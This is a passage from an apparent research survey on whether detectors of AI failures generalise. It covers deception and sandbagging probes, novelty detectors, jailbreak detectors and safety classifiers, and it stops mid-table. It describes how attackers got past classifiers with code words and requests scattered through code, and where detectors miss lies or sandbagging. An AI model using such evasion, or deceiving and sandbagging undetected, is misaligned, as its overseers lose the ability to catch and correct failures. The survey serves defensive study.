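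Simpler ways of choosing components didn't work. The components that the role-play probe relied on most transferred no better than the full activations. Those that best separated sandbagging from honest answers scored below chance on sandbagging when the weights were fitted to role-play. Some of these components may be like the association number in the Paris example, which is linked to truth in one dataset and falsehood in another.

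Finally, Yoo and Skapars tried to choose components without any labels from the target. For each component, GPT-5-mini read the role-play examples at the two extremes, described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs. One highly rated component contrasted denying or deflecting with giving details. A component that mainly separated talk of medical leave from talk of project status scored 3, although the labelled search had chosen it for both targets in the table below.

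| Training data and components | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The descriptions closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for the reports, but only 25% for sandbagging. The result for the reports is better evidence of a shared signal than the labelled search, because a lucky choice of components is less likely to explain it. But sandbagging is the less familiar target, and most of the improvement on it still required labels. The experiment also covers only one model and one fairly small training set.

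### Changes of style and domain

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), an ACL workshop paper, reports a similar gap between what activations contain and what a probe learns. It studied Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The main probes were trained on answers to factual questions, given under instructions to be honest or to lie, and scored at least 0.998 on similar data. On eight unfamiliar styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm, their average score fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest model.

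Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data. Scores on the other four rose to 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger, so the activations had already contained a usable signal. Probes may handle a change of language just as well. Nyoma found that a probe trained on lies in English scored 1.00 on lies in four other languages, even when prompts had the same length, although these lies were again told on instruction.

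Like other probes trained on instructed lies, this one may be detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. Kumar reports that 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive, because the model sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction. A probe can score almost 1.00 on such data only if it also ranks most of those correct answers as deceptive. Training on varied styles seems to have taught the probe to recognise the instruction more reliably.

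Probes also transferred poorly between three domains: false answers given on instruction, role-play, and statements that contradict what the model otherwise appears to believe. Kumar tested whether the choice of layer caused this. For the two largest models, retraining the probes in the layer that worked best for the new domain didn't help, and gaps of 0.34 and 0.43 remained. Removing the influence of uncertainty lowered the probes' AUROC by no more than 0.004, so they weren't just measuring uncertainty.

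Kumar concludes that deception doesn't lie along a single direction. The poor transfer shows that training on one domain didn't find a direction that works in the others. Kumar also reports that probes limited to the first principal component scored 0.61 to 0.80, while those with five components scored at least 0.91. This evidence is weaker because a linear probe on five components adds them into one weighted sum, which is itself a single direction. The comparison only shows that the best direction isn't the one along which the activations vary most.

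### What a successful probe proves

A probe trained on several kinds of failure can catch them all even if they share no signal. Suppose instructed lies raise only the first number in a model's activations and sycophantic lies raise only the second. A probe with the direction (1, 1, 0) catches both but misses a third kind of lie that raises only the third number. The general probe that Ying and colleagues trained on every kind of lie at once may partly combine separate signals in this way.

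They raise this possibility themselves to explain what happened when they pushed a small Llama model's activations along different directions. Most directions specific to one kind of truth made the model favour correct answers slightly more, while the general direction made it favour them slightly less. If the kinds do have separate signals, that supports using a separate probe for each named threat, as Natarajan and colleagues recommend.

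Ying and colleagues also found that a measure of similarity between two probes predicts transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The measure is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it requires a probe already trained on the new kind of failure. Developers therefore can't use it to predict whether a probe will transfer to a kind of failure that nobody has labelled.

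The amount of signal that two kinds of failure share can change during training. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but 0.62 in the version further trained as a chat assistant.

Even a signal that several failures share may not cause them, because a probe can extract information that the model never uses. Fomin's classifier could tell from activations which dataset a prompt came from, though the model probably had no use for that fact. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts stock prices well by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but they aren't what the uncle believes. They adopt three conditions from Harding for saying that a model represents a property. The model's activations must carry information about the property, the model must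 use that information, and the representation must be capable of being wrong.

A successful probe tests only the first condition. To test the second, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In Llama-3.1-70B, Luikham found that directions taken from instructed lies could increase or suppress deception in scenarios without an instruction to lie. Directions taken from those scenarios also affected instructed lies, though less strongly. This is some of the best evidence that two kinds of lie share part of a mechanism, but both kinds came from similar scenarios.

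Such a link may hold in one model but not in another. Al Zami and colleagues tested whether a direction that tracks whether a model knows the answer could separate lies from identically worded honest denials. It scored 0.794 on a Llama model and 0.837 on a Mistral model, but only 0.602 on Qwen, barely better than random directions. On Gemma it did no better than random, although that test had only 34 lies. On Gemma's instructed lies it scored 0.277, so it usually ranked them as more honest than the truthful answers. A developer would therefore have to check for a shared signal in each new model, which requires examples of the failures that are supposed to share it.

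## Detectors that flag whatever is unfamiliar

A developer can train a detector on normal behaviour alone, instead of looking for a signal that all failures share. Such a detector isn't limited to the kinds of failure that people have already labelled, and ordinary transcripts are far easier to collect than lies or attacks. Fang and colleagues proved that no method of this kind works in every possible world. One could still work on the failures that real models produce, if those failures look unusual much more often than harmless behaviour does.

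### Open-set recognition

An ordinary image classifier assigns every picture to one of its training classes, even a picture of something else. Open-set recognition is the task of labelling the known classes correctly while rejecting everything that belongs to none of them. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues first formally defined the task in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013).

Their example is a classifier that learns to separate dogs from birds and frogs. It draws a flat boundary and labels everything on one side "dog", however far it lies from any known dog, so a raccoon on that side is labeled a dog too. A linear probe for lies has the same weakness because it divides the space of activations in two. A new kind of lie that falls on the honest side will pass, even if it looks nothing like the honest answers in the training data.

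Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known examples open space. They define open space risk as the share of the territory labelled "dog" that is open space:

open space risk = (open space labelled "dog") / (all space labelled "dog")

Suppose a classifier measures one feature, all known dogs score between 0 and 10, and the classifier labels everything from 0 to 100 "dog". Its open space risk is 90/100, or 0.9. Adding a second boundary at 12 lowers the risk to 2/12, or about 0.17. A boundary at 8 would lower it to zero but would reject some real dogs. The formal problem is therefore to minimise open space risk plus a weighted measure of errors on known examples. The definition doesn't specify which features to measure or what distance from known examples counts as "far", and later methods differ mainly in those two choices.

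### Scores for unfamiliarity

The simplest score is the classifier's highest probability, and the detector flags inputs for which it is low. A classifier gives each class a raw score, then converts the raw scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^(raw score) for each class by the total over all classes. Suppose a classifier trained only on cats, trucks and aeroplanes gets a picture of a dog and produces raw scores of 5, 1 and 0. The probability of "cat" is then 0.98, so the detector doesn't flag the dog. A picture of a cat sitting on a truck might produce raw scores of 3, 3 and 0. Its highest probability is 0.49, so the detector would flag it, although both objects are familiar.

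*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) argues that a threshold on probability rejects uncertain predictions, which are not the same as unknown classes. Its alternative, OpenMax, also uses the pattern of scores across all classes. For example, a picture of a shark tends to raise the scores for other large fish and whales as well. For each class, OpenMax averages the scores of correctly classified training pictures, then fits a Weibull distribution to the distances of the pictures furthest from that average. It uses this distribution to estimate the chance that a new picture is an outlier, and moves part of the top classes' scores to an extra "unknown" class accordingly.

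In a simplified version of the dog example, OpenMax might estimate an 80% chance that the picture is an outlier among cats and move 80% of the cat score to "unknown". The scores become 1 for cat, 1 for truck, 0 for aeroplane and 4 for unknown, and the probability of "unknown" is 0.89. Bendale and Boult report that OpenMax rejects unfamiliar pictures better than a threshold on probability does. They also acknowledge that an unknown species of shark may produce a pattern too similar to those of known sharks for OpenMax to reject.

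Mahalanobis distance uses a network's activations instead of its class scores. If z is the list of activations for a new input, μ is the average list for familiar inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together, the squared distance is:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

When the features vary independently, D² is the sum of each feature's squared distance from its average, measured in standard deviations. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another has a standard deviation of 10. An input 3 units from average on the first feature has a D² of 9, while an input 10 units from average on the second has a D² of only 1. The same distance from average therefore counts for less on a feature that normally varies a lot.

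However, it weights every feature equally, which is a serious problem when there are thousands. Suppose a new kind of failure shifts one feature by 3 standard deviations and leaves the others alone, and all features follow independent bell curves. A detector that measures only that feature has an AUROC of 0.97. With 100 features, random variation in the other 99 hides most of the shift, and the AUROC falls to about 0.67. With 4,096 features, as in Llama-3.1-8B, it is about 0.53, even though the shift is just as large.

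### Held-out classes in images and documents

Researchers test these methods on images by training a classifier on some classes and then showing it others. Vaze, Han and colleagues found in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) that classifiers more accurate on known classes were also better at detecting images from unknown ones. A well-trained ordinary classifier was competitive with methods designed for open-set recognition. Some apparent progress in detecting novelty may therefore have come from generally better classifiers.

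But high accuracy isn't enough to make a network good at detecting unfamiliar inputs when the known classes are easy to tell apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify cats, trucks and aeroplanes with 95% accuracy. When they then showed it dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its activations for the two almost entirely overlapped.

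Networks trained on a thousand classes do better, but they still miss many unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested 14 of them with scores based on output probabilities and similar measures, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images, which means they caught fewer than 40% of them at a 5% false-positive rate. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a newer and deliberately difficult test, found that every supervised model still accepted most of its unfamiliar images at the same setting, even with the best of 21 scoring methods.

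*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) offers an explanation for both the successes and the failures. It suggests that detectors based on a classifier's scores respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Such a detector would miss an unknown animal pictured beside a familiar car, because the car supplies the familiar features. Similarly, a detector that gives one score to a language model's long report could miss a single false sentence in it. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* has some evidence that fits the hypothesis. For four of eight models trained on images and text, the best detector was the only one that also examined small patches of the picture.

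Some poor results come from badly built tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a document detector with an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The test labeled memos as unfamiliar, but the model had trained on memos and the detector's sample of normal documents included them, so the detector was correct to score them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the same detector scored 0.911. Balachandran also cites Bitterwolf et al. (2023), who found that more than half of the supposedly unfamiliar pictures in some widely used image tests contained objects from familiar classes.

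With the test corrected, plain Mahalanobis distance did well on documents.

| Held-out document type | Mahalanobis distance | Classifier trained with labelled examples of the type |
|---|---|---|
| Memos | 0.937 | 0.985 |
| Forms | 0.914 | 0.967 |
| CVs | 0.880 | 0.992 |
| Scientific papers | 0.862 | 0.959 |

The second column comes from a simple linear classifier that used a different set of measurements, so the gap between the columns is only a rough guide to how much labels help. On one newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, every detector without labels scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the labelled classifier reached 0.882. Balachandran concludes that novelty is often "decodable but not detectable". That fairly describes the newsgroup result but is too pessimistic for the documents. Paper forms look distinctive, whereas posts about Macintosh hardware resemble posts about other computers,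 much as a convincing invented citation resembles a real one.

In *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans*, Ding, Pang and Shen (2022) trained detectors with a few labelled anomalies, such as certain factory defects or lesions in medical scans, and tested them on both the same kinds and others. They observe that existing detectors trained this way often failed on unseen kinds, as Ye and colleagues found with pictures of clothes. Their method adds two components that don't depend on the labelled kinds. One trains on artificial anomalies, and the other measures how far an input departs from normal examples. Across nine datasets, the combination did better than earlier methods on both seen and unseen anomalies. This supports combining a novelty score with a trained detector instead of using either alone.

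### The record in network security

Since the 1980s, network security researchers have tried to catch new attacks by modelling normal traffic. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why few of these systems were in real use, although machine learning worked well for spam filtering and product recommendation. Their main answer is that machine learning is better at finding things similar to known examples than things unlike them. A spam filter trains on both spam and ordinary mail, while an anomaly detector has to describe normal traffic so completely that anything outside the description deserves attention.

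Normal traffic turned out to be too varied for that. New software, an unusually large transfer or a faulty machine can all produce patterns nobody has seen before. Analysts also can't tell what to do about an alarm that only marks traffic as unusual. Sommer and Paxson call this problem a semantic gap between an anomaly and an attack. They recommend choosing a narrow kind of attack and understanding why the detector should be able to find it.

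Language models have at least as much harmless variety, since people ask them about almost anything. A narrower system may be easier to model. An agent that only processes refunds has a fairly stable routine, so an attempt to change its own permissions would stand out.

### Using the scores to find hallucinations

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted two scores from image recognition to language models. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, so they treat each choice as a classification. Their more accurate score measures how close the model came to choosing differently. If z is the list of activations just before the choice, each token c has a list of weights w_c and a constant b_c, and the model chose token a, then the distance to the boundary with another token c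 is:

|(w_a − w_c)·z + b_a − b_c| / ‖w_a − w_c‖

A small distance means that a slight change in the activations would have produced token c instead. The method scales this distance for the size of the activations, then averages it over the leading alternatives and over all the tokens in the answer. A low average suggests a hallucination. The method doesn't train on wrong answers, and it needs only one answer to each question.

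Liu and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.78 on three sets of reasoning questions and two small models. Perplexity, a standard measure of the model's confidence, scored 0.62 to 0.73, and semantic entropy with three answers per question scored 0.59 to 0.70. Liu and colleagues chose the number of alternatives separately for each dataset, but a version that used the whole vocabulary did nearly as well. The detector's advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where answers are only a few tokens long.

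They don't report false-alarm rates for these tests. If the scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.76 would catch about a quarter of wrong answers while flagging 5% of right ones. That could help choose which answers to check, but it wouldn't be enough to justify blocking them.

The method also probably doesn't detect unfamiliarity. The original image scores compare activations with their average over the training data. That average is hard to compute for a large language model, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a point calculated from the model's weights. For one of the two models, that point is zero, so the score involves no comparison with normal examples. In one test of their other score, using this point worked better than using an average taken from real questions (0.66 against 0.63). Without that comparison, the score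 measures how decisively the model chose its words, so it would probably miss errors that a model repeats with confidence.

### Detecting jailbreaks without training on them

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MTK, a detector that follows a prompt through all the layers of a model. MTK uses 800 harmless prompts and 800 plainly harmful requests as reference points. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by distance from the new prompt and records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. An ordinary prompt has harmless neighbours throughout, so its ranks stay low. A jailbreak tends to resemble harmful requests in some layers and harmless ones in others, because it wraps a harmful request in text meant to make the model comply.

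MTK then passes the sequence of ranks to an isolation forest trained only on harmless prompts. The forest splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate one example from the rest. Unusual examples take fewer splits. The average AUROC across ten types of jailbreak and four models was 0.940.

Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. Every detector's threshold allowed false alarms on about 5% of ordinary prompts. The table shows MTK and four of the seven earlier detectors, before and after the team added such harmless prompts to the detectors' training data.

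| Detector | Jailbreaks caught: before | Jailbreaks caught: after | False alarms on dangerous-sounding prompts: before | False alarms on dangerous-sounding prompts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend, which asks a second language model | 99% | 99% | 55% | 26% |
| SmoothLLM, which checks whether small edits change the answer | 95% | 81% | 4% | 2% |
| HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in activations | 83% | 80% | 6% | 4% |
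| SaP, which draws a boundary around safe activations | 73% | 41% | 3% | 1% |
| MTK | – | 95% | – | 2% |

MTK's harmless reference set already included 200 of these prompts, so its results belong in the "after" columns. Its 2% false-alarm rate is therefore for a familiar kind of harmless prompt, and could be higher on a kind the team hadn't thought to include. Adding dangerous-sounding prompts made six of the seven earlier detectors catch a smaller share of jailbreaks, because a wider boundary around harmless prompts also includes more attacks.

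MTK isn't a pure novelty detector either, because although it had no jailbreaks to learn from, it measures whether a prompt resembles known harmful requests. The team made all the test jailbreaks from AdvBench, which also supplied some of the harmful reference points. That overlap probably isn't the main reason for the good results, because some versions that took all their harmful reference points from another collection did at least as well. But a harmful request unlike any in the reference set could still pass, because its nearest neighbours might all be harmless. MTK's results are therefore best read as evidence about new disguises for known kinds of harm.

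### Separating what a prompt asks from how it asks

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) distinguish a prompt's goal, such as cheating in an online exam, from its framing, such as a request to write a film scene in which someone cheats. They designed their detector, FrameShield, to use only the framing, so they expect it to work on goals it wasn't trained on.

The team first had GPT-4.1 write prompts that kept the goal and changed the framing, or kept the framing and changed the goal. A small network then learned from more than 86,000 pairs to extract separate descriptions of goal and framing from a language model's activations. FrameShield collects the framing descriptions of about 1,200 harmless prompts, finds the main ways they vary, and measures how much of a new prompt's framing description that variation doesn't account for. It flags anything above the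 95th percentile for harmless prompts, so it should falsely flag 5% of similar ones.

One version of FrameShield reads the model's last layer. The other reads whichever layer best separates 125 harmful examples from 125 harmless ones. The table gives each version's average accuracy over eight language models.

| Version | Goals used in calibration | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.73 | 0.72 |
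| Layer chosen with labelled examples | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Using labelled attacks to choose the layer helped on familiar goals, but most of the advantage disappeared on new ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.65. These goals were new only to the calibration step, since the network that extracts the framing had trained on the same collection of prompts.

Even the stable results are hard to interpret because the share of harmful prompts may differ between the two columns, as in Young's tests of guards. The paper's accuracy and F1 scores together limit what that share could have been. In the test on new goals, it must have been at least 63% for the last-layer version on Llama-2-7B, but no more than 37% for the other version on Llama-3-8B.

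The same calculation suggests that, for familiar goals, the last-layer version flagged about four fifths of the harmless prompts on Llama-2-7B, far more than the intended 5%. This assumes that about half the test set was harmful, which fits the figures for all eight models. One likely cause of the false alarms is that the collection contains harmless goals in the same framings as harmful ones, such as a novelist who wants a scene about getting home safely after drinking. A detector that ignores the goal can't tell this novelist from someone using fiction to disguise a harmful request.

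### Answers produced by unusual internal processes

A failure can look normal from the outside while the process that produced it is unusual. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, proposed looking for such cases. In the centre's standard example, an AI guards a diamond that is filmed by a camera. Usually the picture looks right because the diamond is there, but a thief could produce the same picture by putting a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. A mechanistic anomaly detector would model why the AI predicts a normal picture in trusted cases, and flag cases where the same prediction has another cause.

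Detecting an unusual process would be especially useful for lies and hidden aims, where a failing answer may be word for word the same as an honest one. But the usual process is hard to describe. Christiano's proposal relies on a formal explanation of a model's behaviour, which nobody can yet produce for a large language model. In practice, researchers apply scores such as Mahalanobis distance to activations or other internal measurements, and hope that an unusual process produces unusual measurements.

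In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many such measurements on models that either answer questions correctly or make systematic errors, depending on a name in the prompt. Some detectors distinguished the two contexts very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. The researchers think the technique might be useful where mistakes do little harm, but not yet where the stakes are high.

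Tests on such a model also need a control, because a detector can score well just by flagging unfamiliar names if the trusted examples never contain the name that triggers the errors. Researchers can check for this by adding harmless prompts with other new names. If the detector flags those as well, it is responding to unfamiliar input rather than to a new process in the model.

### Novelty and failure

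Unfamiliarity and failure are separate properties, so there are four kinds of transcript. In a made-up example, a company again has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 200 contain failures. Of the harmless transcripts, 1% look unfamiliar, perhaps because someone asked for a recipe in a rare dialect. Of the failures, 40% look unfamiliar, and the rest look familiar, such as invented citations in an ordinary format. A perfect novelty detector, which flags every unfamiliar transcript and nothing else, would give these results.

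| | Harmless | Failing |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 989,802 passed | 120 missed |
| Unfamiliar | 9,998 flagged | 80 caught |

Reviewers would find one failure in every 126 alarms, and the detector would miss 60% of all failures. Measuring novelty better can't improve either figure, because the detector already measures it perfectly. The detector is still useful, since random checks would find only one failure in every 5,000 transcripts. It improves on them about 40-fold because failures are 40 times as likely as harmless transcripts to look unfamiliar. That ratio can change quickly. If the company launched its product in a new country and 5% of harmless transcripts looked unfamiliar, reviewers would find one failure in every 626 alarms, even though the model's reliability hadn't changed.

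Li and colleagues make a related mathematical argument. To decide whether an input comes from a new source, a detector should compare how common that input is in the new source with how common it is in the familiar one, but a novelty detector measures only the second. In an example adapted from theirs, the scores of harmless answers follow a bell curve around 0, and those of a new kind of failure follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scores of 2 and −2 are equally unusual for harmless answers, so a novelty detector with a perfect model of those answers treats the two scores alike. But a score of 2 is about 7 times as common among the failures as among harmless answers, while a score of −2 is about 400 times as common among harmless answers as among the failures.

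They conclude that detectors based on activations measure only how far an input is from the training examples, and that those based on probabilities measure only the model's uncertainty about which label to choose. They don't expect a small change in scoring to fix this. Averaging several models or estimating uncertainty more carefully doesn't help either, because both methods still measure uncertainty about the known labels, and some of that uncertainty disappears as the training data grow.

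One possible reply is that their tests sometimes count correct behaviour as an error. They took a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another and set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples. The threshold also accepted more than 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers, just with different sentences. If the model handles these examples correctly, a failure detector should accept them. Anyone who defends the detector this way also concedes the main point, that novelty is the wrong target for finding failures.

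Larger models may do better because they learn much richer features than a network that knows only cats, trucks and aeroplanes. Li and colleagues agree that larger models and more varied training data help, but detection was still imperfect with the largest image model they tested. Even a classifier trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar images fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC, and ordinary novelty detectors did worse. Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful components raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average, but finding them required examples of the new images, and the best components for one dataset made detection worse on others. Yoo and Skapars met the same obstacle when looking for the components of a language model's activations that reveal sandbagging.

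A more practical response is to give the detector information about what else exists. For models trained on both images and text, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* compared each picture with a large vocabulary of things outside the known classes. This method beat the best other detector on six of eight models, by 1.4 to 8.7 points. The results depended heavily on the choice of words, so someone still has to guess roughly what may turn up.

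Training with examples of "anything else" has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the third class, since they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a network to be unsure about a broad collection of unrelated pictures. Detection improved on most of the new classes they tried, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. The network also became more than 10 percentage points less accurate on familiar objects in altered images, because it had learned to doubt pictures it could otherwise have classified correctly.

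## Trials of broader training, prompted judges and fast updating

Because unfamiliarity doesn't reliably indicate failure, many developers have kept detectors built from examples or descriptions of failure and tried to make them catch more kinds. They train a detector on much more varied examples, give a model written rules to apply, or update a detector soon after a new failure appears.

### Training examples written from rules

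Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a large-scale attempt at broader training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed list includes common medicines and school chemistry.

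A language model without the usual safety training writes requests in every category and then answers them. The team multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The team then trains two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's prompt, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway. The allowed list reduces false alarms, much as Qwen3Guard's harmless cake prompts do.

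Sharma and colleagues tested the method on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training data, some of them entirely new. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of these on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions. An earlier prototype, built to be as strict as possible, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

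All these attempts were meant to get answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons, a subject the constitution covers in detail. The 95% therefore measures protection against new styles of jailbreak aimed at a known harm. The team also used its collection of jailbreaks to choose its thresholds, so the figure may be slightly too high.

Adding more kinds of rewriting to the training data generally improved these classifiers, whereas adding more kinds of lie did not improve Hopkins and colleagues' detectors on unseen kinds. One likely reason is that a jailbreak changes how a request is made but not what it asks for. However strangely someone asks for a recipe, a useful answer has to contain the recipe, and the second classifier can learn to recognise it. Different kinds of lie may have no such content in common.

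#### When the answer is in disguise too

Attackers got round this by disguising the answer as well. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe attacks that tell the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. A classifier that reads only the answer then sees mentions of flavourings instead of chemicals. Other attacks scatter a request through a computer program and have the model reassemble it.

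The team responded by having the existing prompt classifier read the prompt and answer together. They gave it no special training or new labelled examples, so the improvement came from showing it more of the conversation. To reduce computation, they then added a linear probe that passes only suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of traffic, to the larger classifier.

| System | Computing cost compared with the 2025 design | Refusals on real traffic |
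|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, prompt and answer read separately | 100% | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer read together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Final version, with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own measurement of the older design, 0.073%, is a fairer baseline. The large improvement is that the final system uses much less compute. In live tests lasting thousands of hours, paid attackers got some harmful answers past both the 2025 prototype and the final 2026 system, but found no single method that drew detailed answers to every test question.

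The probe is interesting in itself because Wang and colleagues' probes did so badly on new datasets. Cunningham and colleagues tested an early version on about 7,000 attack conversations from people whose attacks weren't in the training data. Harmful answers got past the best probe in about 1.4% of attempts, nearly as low a rate as for a classifier built from a whole language model. The guarded model would have refused some attacks anyway, so this doesn't mean the probe caught 98.6% of them. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the classifier did. But the two made different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

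The probe read Claude Sonnet 4's activations, but most of its training text probably came from other models. This mismatch doesn't seem to have stopped it from detecting new attacks. Researchers have worried more about the mismatch for lies, because a model may represent another's lie differently from its own. Hopkins and colleagues designed their experiment partly to test this idea. They trained each model's detectors on lies the model itself had told, but that wasn't enough to make the detectors general.

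### Guards that read the rules each time

A developer can also use a guard that applies whatever policy is in its prompt, instead of training one on a particular definition of harm. A company could then forbid help with gambling just by adding a paragraph to the prompt.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models of this type that write out their reasoning about the policy before giving a verdict. In OpenAI's own test, each model received several policies at once and scored a point only if its verdicts were right for all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model it was trained from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 in its reasoning mode.

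OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better, and that reasoning about every message is slow and expensive. For its own services, it uses small classifiers to choose which content gets this reasoning. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that their trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks than a larger Claude model given instructions, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less. But those classifiers were tested on a subject they had been trained for. On kinds of lie not seen in training, a large judge with no training on lies did better than detectors trained on other kinds of lie.

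#### Whether guards follow a new rule

A guard model can be given a policy and still apply the rules it learned in training. *DynaGuard* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary safety data, which did very little to help it apply unfamiliar rules. Its F1 rose from 41.0 to 79.6 on WildGuard, a test of familiar harms, but only from 26.7 to 33.3 on DynaBench, where each example comes with its own rules.

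*SingGuard* (2026) also warns that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the guard will follow it. To address this, it trains the guard on the same text under different policies, with the correct label worked out again for each one. A guard that has only memorised "weapons are unsafe" will then make mistakes in training whenever the active policy doesn't mention weapons. This is the same idea as breaking a shortcut with matched examples, except that the policy changes instead of the text.

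*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used similar pairs, with policies of up to 100 rules, to train guards for AI agents. Its 4-billion-parameter guard was right 89.3% of the time on the paper's own test set and 71.8% of the time on DynaBench. Some of this difference may be due to the benchmarks, because many DynaBench rules concern style or manners, such as never using emojis, rather than whether an agent's actions are allowed.

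*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of new rules. It has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies, and models must list every rule that the conversation breaks. The first policy has rules that a model can check one at a time. The second adds exceptions and conditions. The third keeps the second's structure but replaces its concepts with invented ones, so that a model can't rely on what it has already learned about safety.

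| Policy | Conversations with every broken rule correctly identified (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|
| Separate rules | 54.0% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 35.3% |
| The same, with invented concepts | 12.9% |

GPT-5.5 was the best of the 15 systems tested. These scores understate how accurately the systems judge individual rules, because one mistake makes the whole list wrong. The policies average about 21 rules. If mistakes on different rules were independent, a model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time would get the full list right in about 53% of cases, and one that was correct 90.5% of the time would do so in about 12%. So GPT-5.5 may still have judged roughly nine in ten rules correctly under the invented concepts. But its error rate per rule would have been about three times as high as with plain rules, an increase that a company checking every message against 21 rules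 would notice.

The invented policies are also harder than most real ones. A company's new rule about cheating in video games, for example, uses ordinary words with their usual meanings. The drop from 35.3% to 12.9% therefore suggests a risk mainly for policies that redefine familiar terms or introduce new ones.

Reasoning before the verdict helps a little. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), guards that reasoned did 3% to 4% better on custom policies than guards that didn't. Reasoning also slows a guard down, so *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) trains one to do most of its reasoning in ten internal steps that it never writes out. That guard averaged 84.5% accuracy on policy benchmarks and ran about 11 times as fast as a similar-sized model that reasons in words.

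Someone still has to write a rule that covers the failure, and the wording can greatly change the result, as Fomin found with four versions of a judge's instructions.

### Asking the model to classify before reading a probe

David and Fomin combined an instruction with a trained probe. After the user's message, they added a 29-token reminder telling the model to begin its reply by labelling the input "malicious" or "benign". They then read the activations at the end of the reminder, before the model had written anything. The reminder adds almost no computation, and the system discards it afterwards, so the user's answer doesn't change.

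They tried several reminders on three models and always tested the probe on a dataset left out of its training. One reminder asked the model to label the input "A" or "B" without saying what the letters meant. Another only told it to read the message carefully. The first three columns of figures show the average change in AUROC, in points, over nine datasets of attacks. The last column shows the average share of attacks the Llama probe caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

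| Reminder | Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Attacks caught, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 31% |
| Read carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 22% |
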